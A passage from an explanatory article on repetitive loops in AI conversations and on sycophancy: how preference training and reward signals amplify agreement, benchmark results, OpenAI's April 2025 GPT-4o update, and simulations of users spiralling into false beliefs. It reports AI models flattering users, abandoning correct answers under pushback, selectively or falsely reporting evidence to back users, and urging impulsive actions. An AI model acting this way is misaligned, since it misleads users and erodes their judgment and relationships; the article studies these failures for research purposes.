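To measure influence in a mixed debate, Ko and Geiping drew a line from model A's usual ending, s_A, to model B's usual ending, s_B. If A's ending in the mixed debate is m, the pull on A is

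α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual ending, and 1 means it reached that ending. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with 0.27. On average, the two models in a pair ended about 24% closer together than their separate self-debates had. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

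There are two reasons to be cautious about the values of α. The term s_A appears in both halves of the product, so random variation in A's usual ending pushes α above zero even if the partner has no effect. Models also moved away from the line by about 0.8 of its length, farther than any model moved along it.

The conversations themselves give better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation it is having, and other models did this more when talking to Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. Models paired with GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. A model can therefore pass on its habits through the transcript alone, which matters when models from several companies work together.

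### Why conversations settle where they do

One explanation is that each reply slightly amplifies a bias in the last one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to an experiment in which someone gave ChatGPT a well-known photograph and asked hundreds of times for the same scene five seconds later. Early frames looked sensible, but eventually every figure became the same racial caricature and the rest of the scene vanished. ChatGPT also distorts an image slightly when a user asks for an exact copy, so the "five seconds" wording isn't essential.

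A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose each message carries over a fraction k of the warmth of the previous one and adds a small amount b of its own:

w_(n+1) = b + k w_n.

If k is below 1, warmth settles at b / (1 − k). That is twice b when k is 0.5 and ten times b when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, warmth never stops growing. A slight lean can therefore produce an extreme conversation, but only if each message strongly echoes the one before.

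Claude Opus 4's gradual passage from curiosity to thanks to rapture fits this explanation well. Ko and Geiping's results on opinions fit only the bounded version, because when both copies of a model had a neutral role, their reported positions levelled off at a value typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. The explanation's weakness is that almost any ending could reflect some bias. A stricter test would measure a model's leanings in single replies and use them to predict where its conversations end.

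Polite endings may also cause repetition. Chat models must answer every message, including a goodbye, and a polite answer to a goodbye is another goodbye. Mythos Preview's conversations about being unable to finish seem to be a direct result. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations, the copies usually did so after about seven turns, with thanks but no spiritual phase. Many of these conversations may have stopped before bliss would have begun, so this doesn't prove that being able to leave prevents it. Politeness also can't explain why GPT-5.2 kept revising its plans or why 13% of Claude's task-based tests ended in bliss.

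The researcher who ran the February experiment favoured a third idea, that a model falls back on base-model behavior when a strange conversation takes it too far from its post-training. Base models do loop readily, and the early Olmo copies, which had received the least post-training, repeated themselves most literally. But they repeated assistant talk they had learned in post-training, such as offers of help and safety guidelines. GPT-5.2's procedures and Mythos Preview's lucid discussions of its own goodbyes don't look like base-model text either.

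These explanations may apply to different stages of the same conversation. Two assistants with no task soon run out of new material. What they write after that depends on the model's tendencies. Once the messages become short and similar, copying from earlier messages can keep them that way.

### Loops with a person in the conversation

Two copies of a model talking to each other lack the new material that a human user normally supplies. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested how the model responds when a user types only "hi" over and over. The model acknowledged the odd pattern in its first seven or so replies, then invented a running story or a series of fun facts and escalated it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. One story followed 11 animals from "Hi-topia" against the villain Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to one or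 two emoji or a bare "hi", much as in the conversations between copies.

Loops also occur when the user has a real task. In the summer of 2025, people using Google's Gemini to fix software posted harshly self-critical replies that it had produced after failing. One reply repeated the sentence "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row. That August, Logan Kilpatrick of Google called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. This repetition resembles the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, although Google didn't give a cause in its brief statement.

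Microsoft had run into a broader version of the problem in February 2023, when it added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. A week after the launch, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. It added that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. New material from the user doesn't always break a loop. In one long chat with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, Bing kept returning to a declaration of love after Roose had changed the subject.

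Two days after that statement, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, where an exchange is one question and one answer. The system cleared the conversation after each session, so the next session began without the old text. A few days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, and relaxed them further over the following months.

A small experiment supports the idea that less context makes loops easier to escape. A reader of the February study fed the output of SmolLM-135M, a very small model, back into it for 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The model kept escaping from its loops when its context was limited to the last 64 tokens, but with 256 tokens its text was almost perfectly predictable by token 15,000 and never recovered. A turn limit also helps by reducing context, but it deletes any earlier conversation the user still needed.

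## How training comes to reward agreement

A chat model can flatter a user in its first reply, before any loop has had time to develop, so the tendency must come from training. The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers above equally good answers that disagree, the reward model learns to do the same, and reinforcement learning turns this slight preference into a strong one.

The last step follows from the optimum for training with a KL penalty of weight β. If agreement adds a bonus δ to an answer's reward, the odds of the agreeing answer rise by a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that went along with a false claim 10% of the time before training would do so 45% of the time afterward. Yet a bonus of 0.1 barely shifts raters' choices, so few people would notice it in the data.

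The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the bonus exists, and the evidence for that is more mixed than the popular account suggests.

### How to test a single answer for sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like the text, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, although they could name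 the right poet when asked.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three later benchmarks that refine these tests. In one of them, SycEval, the model answers a question with a known answer and then faces pushback, first a simple denial and later appeals to authority, arguments and citations. Only regressive sycophancy, in which the model gives up a right answer, is clearly a fault. SycEval separates it from progressive sycophancy, in which the pushback moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one.

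ELEPHANT covers personal advice, where replies can't be checked against an answer key. It records how often a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Many of its prompts come from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. One part of the benchmark presents each of 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side, to test whether a model sides with whoever is speaking by clearing both people of blame.

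The third benchmark, from Perez and colleagues, measures agreement with a user's opinions. Each prompt introduces a user with stated views and asks the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% would be neutral.

The best-known figures on personal advice come from the same Reddit forum. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit readers had blamed the person posting, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The human rate for these disputes is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.

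### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues studied which features of an answer predict human preference, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the rater's choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

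They also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote answers that corrected the user and had a model write a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. The persuasive answer outscored a bare correction 95% of the time, though some of this may be because the reward model scores fuller answers higher, since a bare correction gives no reasons. The persuasive answer usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, since each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard.

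Neither analysis separates deserved agreement from flattery. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who value accuracy will also tend to choose agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by grading both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

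| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The lean towards agreement is small, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap between the first and last columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

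One possible reason is that people judge answers more leniently when the answers agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that preference data will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds a misconception will like an answer that confirms it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it is correct.

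Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that training on a dataset full of valid claims may teach the model a general link between agreement and reward, even when the agreement being rewarded is deserved.

AI judges can introduce the same bias toward agreement without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that made an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B using scoring instructions that either emphasised one of these values or played it down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the value. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it, so the result shows that sycophancy can enter training this way, but not how often it does.

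### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove exactly when reward training makes a model more sycophantic. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty strength; the formulas here keep the earlier meaning.) Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. The optimum then gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀,

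where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the corrections, both weighted by how often the reference model gives each answer. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers the most weight. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0.4 and the remaining 10%, which are unusually charming, score 0.9. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.45. With β at 1, training makes agreement slightly less common. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of agreement by almost six. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can therefore still produce a sycophantic model when the penalty is weak.

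The danger is greatest on questions where the model's answers are inconsistent. A model that answers correctly almost every time has some protection. If it agrees with a false claim only once in 10,000 answers, multiplying the odds by six raises that to only about six in 10,000.

The formal work also shows that the reward can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. When optimisation is weak, which of the two it favours depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.11, so the reward favours correction, because the raters' strong rejection of agreement in one pair outweighs their mild preference for it in the other nine.

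Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favor agreement over correction. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

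The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more answers reduced sycophancy on most prompts, but increased it on the large minority where the reward tended to favour agreement. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the users' factual errors and misattributions of poems. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common.

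### Why users reward it

Crowd workers usually judge answers to somebody else's problem, but Cheng and colleagues studied how people respond to advice about their own conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real dispute with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. In two others, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had found the poster at fault. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

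After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disagreeing one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behavior. Both differences were larger in the imagined disputes, where the first was 43% to 62% and the second was 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

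Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model about 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called the model objective or fair.

The comparison had no neutral version, so some of the difference could come from a dislike of being scolded. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as the reverse. The study left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

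Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic model, a neutral one and one that challenged the user, all unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the sycophantic model higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not detectably higher for practical information.

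The longest experiment split 1,364 people between the three models and a group without AI for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model kept rating its conversations more helpful and said they felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and a rating given at the end of a chat would not measure it.

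It is less clear that people want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective persona below an ordinary assistant on respect, satisfaction and trust, but they didn't rate two sycophantic personas significantly above the ordinary one. A developer may therefore lose approval by making a model blunter but gain little by making it more flattering.

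Warning people doesn't seem to protect them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. The title of another study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), describes the same result for labels that warn about sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

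OpenAI trained directly on this kind of on-the-spot approval in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was one of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. According to the second of the company's two accounts, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably added to the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

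Changing the weights on two reward signals can make training favor flattery, even if raters' preferences stay the same and neither signal is new or broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward takes 0.2 off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.3. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 30%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. If each has 50%, flattery raises it by 0.05. With β at 0.05, the first setting cuts the odds of flattery to 37% of what they were, and the second multiplies them by 2.7.

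Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. But none of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the A/B tests relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures partly captured the same approval that training had just rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model was too sycophantic.

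OpenAI's expert testers, who chatted with the model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good metrics, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

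In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities.

In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI made more specific promises. It said problems with a model's behavior or personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI had said little about this update beforehand because it expected users to notice only a small difference.

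OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It published no reward weights or sycophancy scores and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the contribution of each change is unknown. The experiments on users make the thumbs signal a plausible cause. Memory is another possible cause, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

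### Sycophancy before preference training

If ratings were the only cause of sycophancy, models would become sycophantic only when preference training began. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small open models whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. The table gives their sycophancy scores in percent. The last column includes any later training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

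| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (right answers abandoned) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions echoed) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
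| ELEPHANT (social sycophancy) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and they stress that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high before it as after.

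That percentage makes the later stage look less important than it sometimes was. Tülu's score for echoing opinions rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and more than a third of that rise (7.2 points) came from preference training. The base models' high SycEval scores are also hard to interpret as flattery, because a base model that drops a right answer under pressure may simply be unreliable. One of the largest late increases, an 11.7-point rise in OLMo's score for echoing opinions, came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where there is no obvious reason for training to reward agreement.

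Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't, then measured how strongly each dataset produced activity in that direction. Preference data and fine-tuning data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning sets. Many of these involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may reflect a cheerful tone as well as agreement. Within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, as the older account predicts.

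Fine-tuning examples may carry the effects of earlier preference training, because many were written by frontier models that had already learned from ratings. By imitating these examples, a small open model could learn behavior that another company's training rewarded, much as mentions of goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next through example answers.

These results suggest that fine-tuning often sets the initial level of sycophancy, and that reward training can then raise or lower it. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They added that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but Claude 2's did not. GPT-4o is the clearest sign that reward training can still matter a great deal, since a single update made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

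### Remedies and the opposite error

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from their own condition. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. In the example at the start of this section, m₁/m₀ is e², so λ is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which cancels the bonus exactly. Of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training, so it should sacrifice as little as possible of what training was for.

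They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The developer needs a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them. A model under training will tend to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false claim so mildly that the detector classifies the answer as neutral. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that fine-tuning has already made sycophantic stays that way.

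An easier fix is to change the reward model's input. Before each conversation, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The reward model then picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the exchange, but on the hardest misconceptions it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

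Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking preference data for claims that call for correction, and rebalancing the data if raters rewarded agreement with those claims. Yang and colleagues recommend addressing sycophancy earlier, when selecting text for pre-training and fine-tuning. They also tried subtracting the "agreement" direction from a model's internal activity as it generated text. On 20 test prompts, this lowered each of the three models' average sycophancy score with little loss of coherence, but only OLMo's drop, from 27 to 16 out of 100, was clearly larger than expected by chance.

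Any of these methods can go too far. Suppose a model is given 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and agrees with 90 of the true and 40 of the false. It makes 50 mistakes. If a penalty makes it disagree more often, so that it agrees with 60 of the true claims and 10 of the false, it still makes 50 mistakes, but a test that used only false claims would show sycophancy falling by three quarters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the new mistakes inappropriate pushback, but their main measure doesn't count them, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. SycEval's regressive score has a related gap, because a model can do well by never changing its answer, even when the user has found a real error.

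In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user.

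## How agreement builds up over a conversation

A chatbot's tendency to agree makes a user more certain with every message only if its replies strengthen the user's belief and the stronger belief shapes the next replies. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this loop mathematically and simulated it in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

### A simulated conversation

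The simulated user considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the answer is yes. The true answer is yes. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each piece points to the true answer with a probability of 3/5 and to the false answer with a probability of 2/5.
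3. The bot reports something. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to be made up.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reply is sycophantic with probability π, so π is the long-run share of sycophantic replies. The bot only backs what the user said last and has no goal of convincing her of either answer.

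The update follows Bayes' rule. A headline against vaccines has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so for the belief that they are dangerous,

new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5.

One such message raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69%, and a third to 77%. A message on the other side divides the odds by 1.5, so her confidence depends only on the net number of confirmations. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. This requires odds of 99 to 1, so she needs twelve net confirmations. Eleven give odds of about 86 to 1, and twelve give about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

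The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π. With an impartial bot (π = 0), spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and the rate kept rising to one half at π = 1. At that point the user never receives the real evidence, and she becomes certain of whichever answer she happened to favour early on.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

The steps above also give a formula for the next message. Let p be the user's current confidence in the false answer. A sycophantic reply supports the false answer whenever she has just stated it, which happens with probability p. An impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. The chance that the next message misleads her is therefore

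q = πp + 0.4(1 − π).

With π at 0.5, q passes one half once she is more than 60% confident in the false answer. Above that level, the conversation is more likely to raise her confidence in the false answer than to lower it. With π at 0.1, q never rises above 0.46, so the evidence always favours the truth on average. A spiral then needs a run of bad luck, but sycophancy makes such a run more likely to continue. With no limit on rounds, the chance of a spiral would be about 0.8% at π = 0, 3% at π = 0.1 and 31% at π = 0.5. Stopping at 100 rounds lowers these figures somewhat.

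Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophantic bot with one that makes random errors just as often. Random errors also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. This is because a random error supports the false answer half the time, whatever the user believes, so q is 0.4 + 0.1π and never exceeds one half. Even at π = 1, where every reply is equally likely to support either answer, only about 23% of users would reach the threshold within 100 rounds.

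The results depend heavily on how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70%, based on SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers. But SycEval's overall rate includes cases where the challenge led the model to correct a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite both the overall rate of 58.2% and the 14.7% rate of changes from a right answer to a wrong one. The threshold for π in the formula falls between these figures, since q can exceed one half only if π is above one sixth, or 16.7%. Neither figure measures π directly, and a chatbot may well give way more often on a user's big idea than on a medical question with a known answer.

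### A truthful bot and a warned user

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping the bot from making things up would prevent spirals. Their bot reported only real evidence but still picked the piece that best supported the user's view. Spirals became less common, but their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and rose as π increased.

When the user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64% of the time, and the bot can report that one. When she states the true answer, the bot has to report misleading evidence only if both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. For a bot that is always sycophantic, this gives

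q = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p).

She now tends to move away from the truth only when she is more than about 71% confident in the false answer. Without a limit on rounds, about 15% of conversations would end in a spiral, compared with half of those with the bot that invents evidence.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The warned user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often it does so (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and, after each message, updates her beliefs about both π and the question. If the bot is very sycophantic, she usually notices, discounts its reports and stays near 50%. Spirals were much rarer than for the unwarned user, but still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, spirals became less common because constant agreement is easy to detect.

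Using both remedies together also left some spirals, and the rate was raised when π was 0.2 or higher. For a warned user, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces. The arithmetic supports this, since when a user states the false answer, a truthful bot has to contradict them 36% of the time, which makes it look honest.

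### How rational is the user?

The warned user, whose picture of the bot is accurate, is better support for the title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" than the unwarned user. The unwarned user reasons perfectly, but from the false premise that the bot always reports evidence at random. Someone who trusts a biased source that completely can, unsurprisingly, end up badly wrong.

But an accurate model also limits how often she can be deceived. A Bayesian with a correct model is calibrated, so when she is 99% sure she is rarely wrong. If she starts at even odds, the chance that she ever reaches 99% confidence in the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. Sycophancy can make spirals more frequent at some of those values but can't make them common across the whole range. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases are sometimes small,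 but argue that even a small rate affects many people when a product has a billion users.

In the model, sycophancy can cause frequent spirals in people who take a chatbot's replies at face value, and occasional ones in people who reason perfectly and know what to look for. Real users are probably closer to the first group. A warning label doesn't teach them to calculate π, and, as the last section noted, such labels don't seem to reduce a sycophantic model's influence.

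The model also covers only one question with two possible answers, and the bot is the user's only source of evidence. The formula suggests that if half of the user's evidence came from honest friends or reference works, an always-sycophantic bot would have the same effect as one with π at 0.5, and the chance of a spiral would fall from 50% to about 31%. If nine tenths came from such sources, it would fall to about 3%. By the same reasoning, a user who stops talking to other people becomes more vulnerable even if the chatbot doesn't change.

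A user who begins 90% sure of the truth needs 17 net confirmations of the false answer instead of 12. The simulated user treats the twelfth agreement as fresh evidence, while many people would learn to discount it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this work with a model that includes a love of flattery and the quality of the user's sources. It finds two stable opinions, one of them delusional, once sycophantic feedback passes a critical threshold.

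### An experiment with selected evidence

Batista and Griffiths give a simpler account of the same problem and tested it on people. Suppose a user picks a hypothesis at random according to her beliefs, and a chatbot then supplies examples that fit it. She becomes more confident in that hypothesis, as she would if the examples were independent evidence. But another user with the same beliefs may have picked a different hypothesis and become more confident in that. Averaged over all such users, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where it was:

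E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where h is a hypothesis, d₀ the original evidence and d₁ the chatbot's example. Each user feels that she is learning, while the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. A common wrong guess in this kind of task is that the numbers go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The table shows how many found the rule and how their average confidence changed.

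| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The examples that fitted a guess also fitted the real rule, so the chatbot resembled the truthful but selective bot in the simulations. People became more confident even though it had told them nothing false. The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses.

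A fifth version, told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, did no worse, and 11.8% of its participants found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the warmth. The cause may also be something other than flattery, since a chatbot asked to help with a guessing game may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, so it shows at most how the process begins.

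### Do models give in more as a conversation goes on?

In the simulations π stays fixed, so all the growth comes from changes in the user. Real models could make the spiral worse by becoming more agreeable as a conversation goes on. Most tests of this involve a user who keeps disagreeing with a correct answer.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in conversations of five turns. Their benchmark, SYCON Bench, records how long a model keeps its position (Turn of Flip, where 5 means it almost never gives way) and how often it changes sides (Number of Flip). In a debate where the user only repeated the same disagreement, several large models hardly changed position. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97 for Turn of Flip and Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.85, while the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 and changed sides 2.6 times per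 conversation. GPT-4o scored 4.67 in debates but only 1.23 when the user defended a stereotype with anecdotes, supposed studies and claims that others agreed.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same difference between repetition and fresh argument. *Jagged Judges* (2026) challenged nine models acting as graders. Repeating one mild objection had almost no further effect after the second turn. When another model wrote new objections in response to the grader's replies, verdicts kept changing up to the tenth turn, by which point about half had changed.

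*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test. A language model plays a mistaken user who never concedes and brings a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapses" when it states the user's false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations in which the model had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | False fact, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
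|---|---|---|---|---|---|
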